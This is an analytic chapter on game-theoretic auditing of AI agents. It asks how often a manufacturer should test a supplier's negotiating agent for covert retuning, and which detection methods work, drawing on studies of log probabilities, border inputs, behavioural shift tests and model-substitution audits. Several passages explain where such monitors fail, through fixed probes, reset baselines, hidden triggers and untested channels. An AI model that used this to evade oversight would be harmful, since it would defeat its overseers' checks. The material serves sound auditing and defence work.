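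The two firms deal with each other every week, so the manufacturer may keep testing for fear that the supplier would retune the agent if the tests stopped. Each week of retuning without a test costs the manufacturer 60, the same as 60 tests. But the manufacturer has reason to fear this only if the supplier would notice that the tests had stopped.

### When the supplier cannot see the policy clearly

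A supplier that can see only past weeks must estimate the testing rate from them. *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation* (2019) models a follower in this position, who sees a finite number of the leader's moves, assumes the observed frequencies are the leader's strategy, and responds to that strategy.

Suppose the supplier learns after each week whether the manufacturer tested, and retunes if the manufacturer tested in fewer than 40% of the weeks in a year. Even if the manufacturer keeps to its announced rate, the total can fall below that threshold by chance.

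| True test rate | Chance that a year's count falls below 40% | Manufacturer's average loss per week |
|---|---|---|
| 41% | 41% | 21 |
| 50% | 6% | 3.5 |
| 60% | 0.1% | 0.66 |

A testing rate of 41% is therefore nearly useless if the supplier relies on its own count. A rate of about 60% works well and costs the manufacturer 0.66 a week, much less than the 2.4 it loses without commitment. A contract that the supplier can read would save the manufacturer most of the difference between 60% and 41%.

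Game theory raises a more basic problem than sampling error. As noted in the first section, Bagwell found that slight noise in what the follower sees can destroy the value of moving first. Morgan and Várdy (2005), in *The Value of Commitment in Contests and Tournaments when Observation is Costly*, state that his result covers equilibria in which neither side randomises. For these equilibria, the game with noise has the same outcomes as the game in which both sides move at once.

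Bagwell's argument applies to testing, although Bagwell studied games with a limited set of moves and a test rate can take any value. Suppose the supplier sees a log of tests that contains occasional errors, and is certain that the manufacturer tests in 41% of weeks. If the log shows too few tests, the supplier attributes this to the errors and keeps complying. The manufacturer can then stop testing without consequence, so the supplier had no good reason to be certain.

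A cost of observing the leader's move has the same effect as noise. *The value of commitment in Stackelberg games with observation costs* (Vardy, 2004) analyses a follower who must pay to see the leader's move but then sees it perfectly. If the leader does not randomise in equilibrium, the follower already knows what the leader will do and does not pay to look. The leader's actual choice then does not influence the follower, so commitment is worthless however small the cost.

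Both results depend on the leader's choice being predictable. *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* (van Damme and Hurkens, 1997) proves that Bagwell's game always has another, mixed-strategy equilibrium, whose outcome is close to that of perfect observation when the noise is small. Vardy found the corresponding equilibrium for small observation costs. If the leader randomises among policies, the follower learns something by observing its choice, and being observed gives the leader a reason to keep to the policy it announced.

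The first mover cannot always preserve the value of commitment by randomising. Morgan and Várdy studied contests in which each side chooses how much effort to spend on winning a prize, as when two pressure groups lobby for a law. Each side has a single best effort level, so the first mover never randomises, and if the follower must pay to observe that effort, every equilibrium loses the value of commitment. The value survives if the follower can instead pay to see a result that depends on both effort and luck. A long jumper who knows exactly how hard a rival tried still learns something from the distance the rival jumped. Morgan and Várdy (2013) found that in many other standard games, even a small observation cost gives the players the same payoffs as if the leader's move were invisible. The value of commitment returns when players are not perfectly rational.

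In *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous* (Pelosse, 2024), the second mover chooses how precise a signal to buy, and there is a mixed equilibrium that fully preserves the value of commitment.

Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer (2014), in *How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment*, think the negative results matter little in practice. Those results hold only if the follower has no doubt about what the leader will do. Real followers usually have some doubt about the leader's preferences, beliefs or rationality, so they are willing to spend some resources to check.

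Suppose the manufacturer has announced a testing rate of 45%, and the supplier thinks there is a 10% chance that the manufacturer has secretly stopped testing. The overall chance of a test is then 40.5%, so a supplier that cannot check whether testing has stopped complies and earns 0. A supplier that can check retunes whenever testing has stopped, which earns it 0.1 × 20 = 2 a week on average. It will therefore pay up to 2 a week to check, and a manufacturer that expects these checks has a reason to keep testing.

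The benefit of committing to a testing policy also depends on how often the supplier observes it. In an example by Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer, two firms choose their output. Each earns 6 if neither sees the other's choice. If the first firm visibly commits to a high output, it earns 7 and the second firm earns 2. In a variant, the second firm sees the first firm's choice only with some probability, and the first firm does not know whether it has. If that probability is at most two thirds, the only equilibrium without randomising gives both firms 6. If it is at least three quarters, the first firm again earns 7.

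The experiments mostly favour commitment. *Perfect versus imperfect observability* reports a test of Bagwell's prediction using four versions of a game similar to his, each with a different signal quality. The data from experienced players did not support the prediction. In Morgan and Várdy's 2004 experiment on observation costs, leaders kept most of their advantage when observing was cheap but lost it when observing was expensive. Both experiments used simple games with few possible moves, and neither tested whether people can recognise a testing rate from its results. Still, they suggest that the manufacturer should make its testing records easy for the supplier to check, and that small imperfections in the records will not ruin the policy.

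### A fixed stock of tests

A contract may give the manufacturer a fixed number of tests rather than a rate, for example one audit per quarter. This is the setting of Dresher's game, which von Stengel generalises. The supplier sees each test as it happens. A test always detects a change made in the same week but never an earlier one, and detection ends the game. Von Stengel's parameter b is the penalty as a multiple of the gain from the violation.

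In an example with one test and three weeks, b = 1, so the supplier loses as much when caught as it gains when it escapes. With one test and n weeks left, where n is at least 2, the manufacturer uses the test in the current week with probability 1/(n + b). This probability is 1/4 in the first week and, if the test is still unused, 1/3 in the second. If the manufacturer still has the test in the third week, it uses it for certain. The overall probability of testing is therefore 1/4 in the first week, 1/4 in the second and 1/2 in the third.

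Under this schedule, the supplier has no best time to act. Suppose it plans a single change that earns 1 if undetected and loses 1 if caught. If it acts in the first week, it escapes three times in four and expects 3/4 − 1/4 = 1/2. If it waits until the manufacturer has used the test, it gets a week with no risk of a test half of the time and again expects 1/2.

In the trading example the penalty is four times the gain, so b = 4 and the probabilities become 1/7, 1/6 and 1. A larger penalty makes an unused test a stronger deterrent, so the manufacturer holds the test back longer. The supplier's expected gain over the three weeks is 2/7 of 20, or about 5.7.

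Like Dresher's inspector, the manufacturer can follow this schedule without knowing whether it has already missed a change. If only one change is planned and it has already happened, no later test can catch it in this model, so the manufacturer loses nothing by acting as if the change were still to come.

With several planned changes, the reason is less obvious. Say two weeks and one test remain, the supplier has a change that would earn it r, and the manufacturer tests this week with probability p. If the supplier waits, it earns r only when the test comes this week and leaves the last week free, an average of pr. If it retunes now, it earns r if there is no test and loses br if there is one, an average of (1 − p)r − pbr. The two averages are equal when p = 1/(2 + b). This probability does not depend on r, so it is the same whichever of the supplier's planned changes comes next.

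Von Stengel proves that, under his assumptions, the testing schedule can ignore missed violations if and only if the penalty is proportional to the gain. Suppose the penalty were always 80, but the supplier's first change earned 20 and its second 40. With two weeks left, the correct probability of testing would be 1/6 before the first change and 1/4 after it, so the manufacturer would have to know whether the first change had been made. A contract can avoid this problem by setting damages at a fixed multiple of what the change earned.

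If the manufacturer can commit to the schedule, the probabilities stay the same, but the supplier now waits until the manufacturer has no tests left before retuning the agent. In the three-week example with b = 4, the manufacturer uses its test before the last week with probability 2/7. If the supplier plans a single change, the manufacturer's expected loss is 2/7 of 60, or about 17, compared with about 42 without commitment. These figures exclude the cost of the test. The supplier's expected gain is 5.7 in both cases.

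Commitment therefore does not solve the problem of a supplier that can count the tests. The table shows the supplier's expected gain over ten weeks for different numbers of available tests, again assuming a gain of 20 and a penalty of 80.

| Tests in ten weeks | Supplier plans one change | Supplier retunes as often as it can |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.9 | 64.3 |
| 2 | 7.1 | 23.8 |
| 3 | 3.2 | 8.0 |
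| 4 | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

An announced testing rate works better than a fixed number of tests, even when the average number of tests is the same. If a test never misses a change, testing with a probability of 20% each week removes the profit from retuning and uses an average of two tests in ten weeks. With a fixed stock of two tests, the supplier still expects to gain 7.1 or more, because it knows that no more tests will come after the second. Von Stengel suggests that a treaty could specify an overall inspection frequency and a public randomisation device instead of a fixed number of inspections. The two firms could include the same terms in their contract.

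### Should an auditor disclose how much it audits?

Lin, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Forgetting*, compare announced and secret audit levels in a game-theoretic model of *machine unlearning*, the removal of a person's data from an AI system that has already learned from it. Removal makes the system less accurate, so a company has a reason to do it badly. The company chooses how thoroughly to remove the data, and an auditor chooses how many statistical tests to run.

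The company chooses a number ε, with smaller values meaning more thorough removal. In the simplest version of the model, m tests detect poor removal with probability 1 − e^(−mε). At ε = 0.1, one test detects it about 10% of the time and ten independent tests about 63% of the time. If the company fails any test, it pays a fine and has to redo the removal. The auditor cares about fine revenue, the cost of tests and how well companies comply.

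When the auditor keeps the number of tests secret, its choice cannot influence the company, so the auditor considers only fines and costs. When it announces the number, it also considers how the company will respond. Lin and colleagues prove that the auditor is always better off announcing. In their simulations, disclosure raised the auditor's payoff by up to 563% and the company's by up to 41%. They took the model's accuracy figures from a small classifier of handwritten digits trained on 1,000 images, so the percentages are weak evidence of the size of the effect in large systems.

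An auditor can gain from announcing its testing policy even when compliance gets worse. If it gives enough weight to revenue relative to compliance, it announces fewer tests than it would run in secret, and the company removes the data less thoroughly. The auditor spends less on tests and collects more in fines, while the people who asked for the removal are worse off.

The manufacturer would not gain by announcing a testing rate just below 40% to invite retuning, even if it received the supplier's penalty of 80 as damages. At that rate, it would catch one change in five and come out 70 ahead each time, but it would lose 60 on each of the other four, for an average loss of about 34 a week. Full deterrence costs 0.4 a week. An outside auditor that keeps the fines but isn't harmed by the violations has different incentives, which matters if the manufacturer outsources its testing.

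Lin and colleagues contrast their result with unannounced inspections by European data protection authorities. An auditor can disclose how much it tests and still keep the dates secret, as the manufacturer does with its roulette wheel. The model also assumes that the company believes the announcement and that the auditor keeps to it.

### Making the promise binding

The manufacturer gains $2,000 a week, or $104,000 a year, from a believable promise. That is the most it should pay each year for lawyers, record-keeping and everything else that makes the promise believable.

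A prepaid testing contract most directly removes the manufacturer's temptation to skip tests. The manufacturer pays an outside firm for a year of testing at a rate of 41% and cannot get the money back, so skipping a test saves it nothing. However, a testing firm that receives a flat fee saves the cost of every test it skips, so it now has the same temptation. The manufacturer could instead place the money with an escrow agent, who pays the testing firm for each completed test and returns money to the manufacturer only for weeks in which the draw called for no test.

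The manufacturer should contract for a rate of testing rather than a number of tests, for the reason shown in the ten-week table. The supplier must also be able to read the contract. Katz's finding about contracts that outsiders cannot see applies to the manufacturer as much as to the supplier. A secret agreement with a testing firm would not convince the supplier that the manufacturer is committed to testing, and neither would an agreement that the manufacturer and the firm can quietly cancel.

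Alternatively, the manufacturer can put up a bond and lose part of it whenever it misses a test. *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers* (2024) studies leaders who commit both to their own actions and to payments that depend on the outcome. In the trading example, skipping a test saves 1, so a forfeit slightly above 1 is enough to deter skipping if someone notices every missed test. If the supplier receives the forfeit, it can profit by obstructing tests, so the money should go to a third party, or the contract should treat refused access as a breach.

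The manufacturer does not have to commit to an exact testing rate. *The Limits of Limited Commitment* (2022) examines leaders who can only rule out some of their actions, and finds that the precise form of a commitment matters more than its amount. Guaranteeing tests in at least 41% of weeks works as well as fixing the rate, because the supplier complies and the manufacturer then has no reason to test more. But if a budget rule limits testing to 30% of weeks, the supplier knows it gains by retuning, and the manufacturer loses about 53 a week even if it tests as often as the rule allows.

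To verify the testing rate, the supplier needs evidence of the random draws that set the test dates, as well as of the tests. The testing firm could draw the year's schedule in advance, leave a sealed copy with a notary and open it at the end of the year. The supplier would not know the dates until then, when it could compare the schedule with the test log.

The contract also has to set the standard of evidence. Otherwise, a manufacturer that must test but wants to avoid awkward accusations could tell the testing firm to report a change only when the firm is almost certain. In the false-alarm example, lowering the false alarm rate from 0.65% to 0.5% is enough to make retuning profitable again, even with a test every week.

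## What a test can detect and how thorough it should be

So far the manufacturer's test has had a power of 0.5. Its real power depends on the testing method, the number of questions and what the supplier has changed. The manufacturer cannot inspect the agent's weights or instructions, so it has to send the agent messages and study the replies.

### Comparing two samples of replies

The tester first sends the agent a fixed set of prompts, while it has reason to trust the agent, and stores the replies as a baseline. Later it sends the same prompts again and checks whether the new replies differ from the baseline by more than chance would explain.

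Even an unchanged agent varies its replies, because a language model usually picks each *token* (a word or part of a word) at random from a probability distribution. Many testers account for this with a permutation test. They measure the difference between the old and new replies, then shuffle all the replies together, split them at random into two groups and measure the difference again. After perhaps a thousand shuffles, they know how large a difference chance alone produces. A tester that reports a change only when fewer than 5% of the shuffles produce a difference at least as large as the real one has a false alarm rate of about 5%.

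The main methods measure different things, and the cheapest measures log probabilities. Before a model picks a token, it assigns a probability to every candidate, and some APIs return the logarithms of the highest ones. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* describes a test that sends the single letter "x" and asks for one token in reply. The log probabilities vary slightly between identical requests, partly because servers process different users' requests together. The test therefore averages each token's log probability over several requests, repeats this at a later date, and measures the difference as the average gap between the earlier and later values.

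A meaningless prompt is enough because fine-tuning alters nearly all of a model's weights and so shifts its reply to almost any prompt. The test can detect a single step of fine-tuning, but it needs log probabilities. OpenRouter is a gateway to many providers' models, and only 23% of its working endpoints (each one model as served by one provider) returned log probabilities. A supplier's negotiating agent would not provide them either, because it returns only messages.

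Chauvin and colleagues designed a test that needs only the reply itself. It uses *border inputs*, prompts for which two or more tokens tie as the model's top choice. The tester proceeds as follows:

1. Set the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero, so that the model should always give its top choice.
2. Send many short prompts three times each, and keep five that produced more than one reply.
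3. Record 50 baseline replies to each of the five.
4. At every later check, send each of the five prompts three more times.

Even a slight change to the weights tends to break the tie, after which the model gives the same token every time. Chauvin and colleagues prove that, as the temperature approaches zero, the signal from a small change grows without limit relative to the noise if there is a tie, and vanishes if there is none. One prompt would be weak evidence, because an unchanged model that picks two tokens equally often will give the same one three times in a row in a quarter of cases. If the five prompts behave independently, an unchanged model will do so on all five only about once in a thousand checks. Roughly three quarters of the 131 commercial endpoints in the study had at least one border input.

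Other tests compare whole replies. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, count the positions at which two replies to the same prompt contain the same token. If nothing has changed, a new reply should resemble a baseline reply as closely as two baseline replies resemble each other. With 25 prompts and about ten replies to each, the test had a median power of 77.4% against models that ran at lower numerical precision or carried a hidden watermark. It also detected fine-tuning on computer code from the model's continuations of Wikipedia passages. It caught every swap between unrelated models, but only about three quarters of swaps between some closely related Llama models.

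In *You've Changed*, Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025) reduce each text to simple features such as word count, emotional tone and variety of vocabulary. They then compare two samples of texts using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of a feature. Word count worked best in their hardest trials, in which a newer model gradually replaced an older one. With 11,000 texts in each sample, more than most negotiating partners could collect, this measure detected 97% of three-percentage-point differences in the newer model's share, but no two-point differences.

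Dima and colleagues also tested hidden instructions, which are closer to what the supplier might use. They had a Llama 3 model write three sets of 3,000 fictional book reviews. For one set, they added a line to the system prompt calling the model the darkest and saddest ever. For another, the line called it the brightest and happiest. Both lines began by telling the model to ignore them. Reading sample reviews did not reveal the effect, but the test distinguished all three sets. Both lines, even the cheerful one, made the reviews less positive on average, so the manufacturer could detect a hidden instruction and still guess wrongly what it said.

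### Accuracy and cost

To compare methods, *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* introduced TinyChange, a benchmark that makes 58 altered versions of a model, some almost identical to the original. The table gives results for five small open models. AUC is the probability that a test gives a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The costs assume hourly checks at GPT-4.1 prices.

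| Method | AUC | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| 100 algebra questions from the MMLU benchmark | 0.878 | $332 |
| Whole replies, as in Gao and colleagues | 0.670 | $146 |

Gao and colleagues' method does much worse on TinyChange than in their own trials because TinyChange includes far smaller changes. On an extended version of the benchmark with nine models, border inputs reached an AUC of 0.9 for $2.20 a year. The best other method that also uses only replies reached 0.61 for the same money and 0.88 for $67 a year.

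An AUC can be roughly converted into a power. If the scores of changed and unchanged models follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.9 corresponds to a power of about 57% at a false alarm rate of 5%. The manufacturer's figure of 0.5 is therefore reasonable for small changes. But results vary widely around the average, since every method catches the largest changes in the benchmark and has difficulty detecting the smallest.

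### Changes in commercial services

The 37 suspected changes mentioned earlier also come from the log-probability study, published in December 2025. The researchers queried the 189 endpoints, from ten providers, every hour for more than four months and collected over 1.7 million responses. For each endpoint, they compared one set of 24 hourly responses with the next. They counted a change only if the difference was large in absolute terms and at least 12 standard deviations above that endpoint's recent average.

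The suspected changes were on 29 endpoints from seven providers, and the overall rate was 0.86 changes per endpoint per year. The rate was highest at Fireworks, at 2.2 a year, while OpenAI's 19 endpoints showed none. All but three of the changes affected models with openly published weights, which users might expect to be the most stable.

The researchers asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes in June and July 2025. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. Since no provider confirmed a specific change, nobody outside these companies knows how many of the 37 suspected changes were real. The test's strict rule should produce few false alarms but must also miss many small changes.

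Chauvin and colleagues later used border inputs to check 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. That is about 2.4 changes per endpoint per year, nearly three times the earlier rate, although the endpoints and criteria differed. A public changelog confirmed one of the changes, in which Together AI had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different one twice the size. In *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs*, Chauvin argues that small changes are fine as long as providers disclose them, so that users can check their own applications.

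More recent work shows that a baseline can go out of date quickly. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) repeated a fairness audit of language models after a year. Of the original models, only OpenAI's was still available under its old identifier. Between rounds, Google had replaced one Gemini model with its successor without changing the identifier. *GardenBench* (2026), a small benchmark that runs daily, recorded a slight drop in GPT-5.6 Sol's performance between 26 and 27 July. Two days later, OpenAI announced that it had changed the model after release. The benchmark's scores fluctuate from day to day, so the drop alone would have been weak evidence of a change.

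A tester can also miss a change by testing through the wrong channel. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) measured how far chatbots endorsed a piece of ethnonationalist pseudo-science. In October 2025, Grok 4's scores on its website ranged from 10 to 92. Two weeks later they ranged from 70 to 75, though no version change was documented. The average score through the API was 24.8 both times, so a tester who used only the API would have missed the shift. Similarly, the manufacturer would learn little from a special test account provided by the supplier unless it connected to the same agent that handles real orders.

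### Did anything change, and does it matter?

All these methods test whether the agent's output has changed at all. The manufacturer wants to know whether the agent still follows the declared bargaining policy, and a change in output is poor evidence about that.

Harmless causes often trigger sensitive tests. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that sends 800 short requests per check and compares the replies with a baseline. In trials, it detected a new model version, a different serving program and lower numerical precision at the next check, but it took 18 checks to detect a small change in temperature. After the monitor raised an alarm about the provider Parasail in December 2025, Parasail explained that a machine had failed and that it had switched hardware suppliers. At another provider, DeepInfra,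 nearly every check of one model raised an alarm.

The size of the difference also does not show how much the difference matters. Gao and colleagues applied their test to 31 commercial endpoints for Llama models and found that 11 did not match the weights Meta had published. The distance between pairs of endpoints explained only about 39% of the variation in the gap between their scores on a programming benchmark. Some pairs gave very different replies but were equally bad at the task.

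If testing deters the supplier, every alarm comes from chance or a harmless update. Suppose the supplier's model changes 0.86 times a year, as in the log-probability study, and the contract imposes the full penalty of 80 for any change. If the manufacturer detects every change, an honest supplier loses about 69 a year. The penalty should therefore depend on a second test that measures bargaining behaviour.

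*An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) provides a template for such a test. The tester chooses one behaviour and a way to score each reply for it from 0 to 1, then sends the same prompts to the original and current models and compares the distributions of scores. Evidence accumulates across batches of prompts, so the tester can stop as soon as it has enough. A tolerance parameter sets how far apart the distributions may be before the test counts the difference as a change.

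Richter and colleagues first tested for any change at all in the toxicity of replies, after removing the safety training from three models in stages. With up to 2,000 replies from one of them, Llama 3, the test detected even the least altered versions almost 80% of the time, and false alarms stayed below 5%. They then tested translation, this time tolerating differences no larger than the one made by adding worked examples to the prompt. When they compared Llama 3 with a much better translator, the test detected a difference above this tolerance in nearly every run after only 100 samples.

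The manufacturer could score how much the agent raises its price when an order is urgent, and set the tolerance wide enough to allow ordinary updates. It has to choose which behaviour to score in advance, and it needs either continued access to the original agent or a large stock of its recorded replies. Richter and colleagues caution that their test is not designed to find isolated changes, such as a hidden trigger that ordinary prompts never set off.

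Testing each kind of task separately reduces this risk. In a small manual trial of Claude models, *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) found that database and login code stayed stable from one model to the next, while tasks that required structured data drifted. An overall score would have hidden this difference. One database function passed every test one day and failed a security test the next, even though the model name was the same.

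Abraham and Bucknall propose disclosure rules with a similar division. If a change shifts a model's capabilities or its refusals by more than a set amount, the provider would have to evaluate the model again. For a measurable drift in behaviour, the provider would only have to update the documentation, and it would log any edit to a component such as the system prompt. They describe their numerical thresholds as illustrative. The log would be especially useful to the two firms, because the manufacturer could discount an alarm that coincided with a logged hardware change and investigate one that had no matching log entry.

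*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied Gao and colleagues' method to resellers of well-known models and found that several served something other than the model they advertised. It warns that passing the test does not certify the model, because the test covers only the prompts the tester used.

### How many probes to send

Suppose a retuned agent behaves differently in a share s of situations, and the manufacturer sends n independent *probes*, test messages that each present one situation drawn at random. Each probe misses the change with probability 1 − s, so all of them miss it with probability (1 − s)^n. The power of the test is therefore

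w = 1 − (1 − s)^n.

| Share of situations affected | Probes for 50% power | Probes for 95% power |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 | 29 |
| 2% | 35 | 149 |
| 1% | 69 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 2,995 |

When s, the share of situations affected by the change, is small, a test needs about ln(1/m)/s probes, where m is the acceptable probability of missing the change. Halving s doubles the number of probes. Reducing m from 5% to 0.25% also only doubles it.

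Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, find roughly the same pattern for gateways that secretly send a fraction of requests to a cheaper model. They prompt the service for random numbers or strings, because each model's attempts at random output have their own biases. Before querying the suspect service, they use samples from known models to calculate how many requests the audit will need. For pairs of models distinct enough to tell apart, the test had an 85% detection rate when a gateway diverted 30% of requests, and a 1.7% false alarm rate. It also flagged 14 of 15 pairs of live providers that claimed to serve the same model, because of differences in numerical precision and software.

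The formula assumes that the manufacturer recognises changed behaviour whenever a probe triggers it, and never mistakes normal behaviour for a change. Real replies are more ambiguous. If a different model answers 10% of 200 requests, the formula gives a power of almost exactly 100%. *API-TAIL* reports measured power of between 33% and 100% in four such cases, with false alarm rates below 10%.

Even a little noise makes the test much less reliable when s is small. With 57 probes and s = 2%, the formula gives a power of 68%. But if an honest agent also gives a suspicious reply 1% of the time, and the manufacturer reports a change after a single suspicious reply, it will wrongly accuse an honest supplier in 44% of tests. Requiring three suspicious replies reduces false alarms to 2%, but it also reduces the power to 24%.

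The manufacturer can often gain more by choosing better probes than by sending more. If the supplier has changed only how the agent prices urgent orders, and one probe in fifty concerns an urgent order, then s is 2% and the manufacturer needs 149 probes for 95% power. If half of the probes concern urgent orders, s rises to 50% and five probes are enough. This is the same principle as testing more often in urgent weeks, but it works only if the manufacturer guesses correctly where the supplier would make the change and the agent does not recognise the probes.

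### Choosing frequency and depth together

Deterrence depends on the overall chance of detection, pw, which has to exceed 20% in the trading example. The manufacturer can exceed that threshold with frequent shallow tests or rare thorough ones. The cheaper option depends on how much of a test's cost is fixed.

Suppose that each test costs $50 to set up, each probe costs another $1, and a retuned agent behaves differently in 2% of situations. These figures are invented, and they ignore false alarms. A test with n probes has a power of 1 − 0.98^n, so to reach 20% the manufacturer must test with probability p = 0.2/(1 − 0.98^n). Its average weekly cost is

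0.2 × (50 + n) / (1 − 0.98^n).

| Probes per test | Power | Weeks with a test | Average cost per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 22% | 93% | $58 |
| 30 | 45% | 44% | $35 |
| 57 | 68% | 29% | $31 |
| 149 | 95% | 21% | $42 |
| 299 | 99.8% | 20% | $70 |

The cheapest plan is to test in about 29% of weeks, sending about 57 probes each time. Statisticians often aim for a power of 95%, but here that would cost a third more without deterring the supplier any better. The later probes in a long test add little because an earlier probe has probably found the change already. Very short tests also waste money because the manufacturer has to run them nearly every week and pay the fixed cost each time.

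Using between 45 and 75 probes costs at most about 4% more than the cheapest plan, so the manufacturer does not need to know its costs precisely. A mistake about s, the share of situations the change affects, is much more serious. If the change affects only 0.5% of situations, running 57 probes in 29% of weeks gives a 7% chance of detecting it in any given week.

A lower fixed cost favours shallow, frequent tests.

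| Fixed cost per test | Best number of probes | Weeks with a test | Average cost per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | 130 | 22% | $136 |
| $50 | 57 | 29% | $31 |
| $5 | 21 | 58% | $15 |
| $1 | 12 | 93% | $12 |

A test that needs a lawyer's approval, new test accounts and an expert to read the results belongs near the top of the table, and an automated script belongs near the bottom. If the manufacturer can run at most one test a week, each test needs at least 12 probes, because 11 would give a power of just under 20%, which is too low even with weekly testing.

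### A cheap screen before a thorough check

The manufacturer can also combine the two kinds of test by running a cheap screen for any change in output, then checking bargaining behaviour thoroughly only when the screen raises an alarm. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* recommends its own method for this purpose, and Richter and colleagues suggest that their test could also be used to decide when a full evaluation is worthwhile.

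Suppose the screen costs $1 and has a power of 60%, close to what an AUC of 0.9 implies. It also raises an alarm in 10% of runs on an honest agent, because of chance or routine updates. The thorough check uses 149 probes, costs $199 and has a power of 95%. If the two tests err independently, a retuned agent fails both with a probability of 0.6 × 0.95 = 57%. With an honest supplier, each screening costs an average of 1 + 0.1 × 199, or about $21.

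Screening every week therefore gives nearly three times the necessary chance of detection and costs two thirds of the $31 needed for the best single-stage plan. If the manufacturer wants only the necessary 20%, it can screen in just over 35% of weeks and spend about $7 a week. The thorough check also protects an honest supplier, because switching hardware may trigger the screen but should not change how the agent prices urgent orders.

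The savings depend on whether the screen can detect the change the supplier would make, because the two-stage test's power cannot exceed the screen's. A new instruction that takes effect only for urgent orders might barely change the replies to unrelated prompts, and a rule that sends urgent orders to a different model would not change them at all. If the screen's power against such changes is below 21%, the two-stage test cannot reach the threshold even when the manufacturer screens every week. If that power is 10%, the manufacturer would do better to drop the screen and go back to running 57 probes in 29% of weeks.

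Routine updates create a further difficulty, because the manufacturer needs a new baseline for its screen after each one. The monitor that Leshin and colleagues built resets its baseline to the latest replies whenever it detects a change, which suits a customer who wants a record of when a service changed. But if the supplier retunes its agent on the same day as a routine update, the new baseline will include the retuned behaviour, and later screens will not flag it. The thorough check should therefore compare the agent with the policy the supplier declared in the contract, however many updates have happened since.

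## Detection delay and the timing of tests

In the model so far, the supplier decides afresh each week whether to retune its agent. In practice, it can leave a changed instruction in place and collect the extra profit until a test detects the change. The manufacturer therefore needs to know how long a change is likely to go undetected, which depends on when it runs its tests.

### Testing at random times

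Suppose the supplier makes a milder change than before. It earns g = 5 a week until the manufacturer detects the change, and the penalty B is still 80. The manufacturer tests at random moments, r times a week on average. A test is equally likely at every moment, whatever happened before, and each test independently detects the change with power w. (This ignores the time the manufacturer needs to collect enough replies for a verdict.)

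Tests find the change at an average rate of rw per week, so it survives for 1/(rw) weeks on average. By then the supplier has earned g/(rw), and it now pays B. Retuning loses money if g/(rw) is less than B, which is the same as

r × w × B > g.

The left side is the average weekly penalty for retuning, and the right side is the weekly gain. With a power of 0.5, the two are equal at r = 5/(0.5 × 80) = 0.125, or one test every eight weeks on average. The change then lasts 16 weeks on average and earns 80, which equals the penalty. Retuning loses money if the manufacturer tests more often than once every eight weeks on average.

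The longest average detection delay the manufacturer can allow is the penalty divided by the weekly gain, here 80/5 = 16 weeks. It can meet that limit with a test of power 0.5 every eight weeks or a perfect test every sixteen. For the original change, worth 20 a week, the limit is four weeks, so the manufacturer must run the test of power 0.5 every two weeks. That is slightly more often than in the one-week model, which required testing in 40% of weeks, because the supplier now keeps everything it earned before the test instead of losing that week's gain when caught.

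The supplier cannot improve its position by removing the change early. Each week of retuning earns 5 and carries the same average penalty however long the change has been in place, so if 20 weeks of retuning lose money, one week does too. Noticing each test does not help the supplier either, because a test this morning does not help it predict when the next will come.

False alarms at these rates have little effect on how often the manufacturer has to test. If 5% of tests on an honest agent raise a false alarm, and each false alarm costs the supplier 20, the manufacturer has to test every 7.8 weeks instead of every eight.

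The assumption that tests err independently matters much more. If the manufacturer sends the same probes every time and they do not cover what the supplier has changed, every test will miss the change. A power of 0.5 could then mean that the first test detects half of all possible changes and no test ever detects the rest. A supplier that knew which changes were undetectable could retune at no risk. The manufacturer should therefore draw fresh probes for each test.

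### Discounting, decisive deals and recovered gains

An impatient supplier might seem harder to deter, since the gain starts today and the penalty comes later. Let ρ be the rate per week at which the supplier discounts future money. The total value of retuning is then

(g − rwB) / (ρ + rw).

The discount rate appears only in the denominator, which is always positive, so it changes the size of the profit or loss but not its sign. If the manufacturer tests every ten weeks, which is too seldom to deter retuning, retuning is worth 20 to a patient supplier and 16.7 to one that discounts at 1% a week. Both would retune, and both would stop if the manufacturer tested every eight weeks. The supplier discounts a distant penalty, but it discounts the distant gains that precede it just as heavily. A chance that the contract ends at random has the same effect as discounting, provided that it ends both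 the gains and the risk of a penalty.

The condition changes if most of the gain comes from one deal. Suppose the two firms negotiate next year's framework contract in a single afternoon, and a retuned agent would win the supplier an extra 200. If the manufacturer discovers the change a month later, the supplier keeps the 200 and pays 80. It still gains 120 even if discovery is certain, so no rate of later testing can deter it.

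A test before the signing can still work, because a supplier caught then loses the 200 as well. The chance of detection must exceed 200/(200 + 80), or 71%. One test of power 0.5 is not enough, but two independent tests on the same day detect the change 75% of the time.

Recovering past gains has the opposite effect. If the contract lets the manufacturer reclaim half of what the supplier earned from the change, the supplier in effect gains 2.5 a week, and a test every 16 weeks is enough to deter it. If the manufacturer can reclaim 80%, it needs to test only every 40 weeks. With full recovery, any rate of testing deters a supplier that does not discount.

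Here the discount rate does matter, because a supplier that repays its gains without interest has had free use of the money. At a rate of about 5% a year, full recovery without interest requires a test roughly every 67 weeks. To recover the gains, the manufacturer must also work out when the change began, which it can do only if it has kept old replies or can see a record of the supplier's settings.

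### One interim test before a thorough audit

Arms control researchers studied detection delay under a different arrangement, in which an inspector makes a thorough check at the end of each year and a quicker one earlier in the year. Nuclear plants take a physical inventory at year's end, and Krieger (2008), in *On the Asymptotic Behavior of a Discrete Time Inspection Game*, explains that interim inspections are meant to detect a diversion of material sooner.

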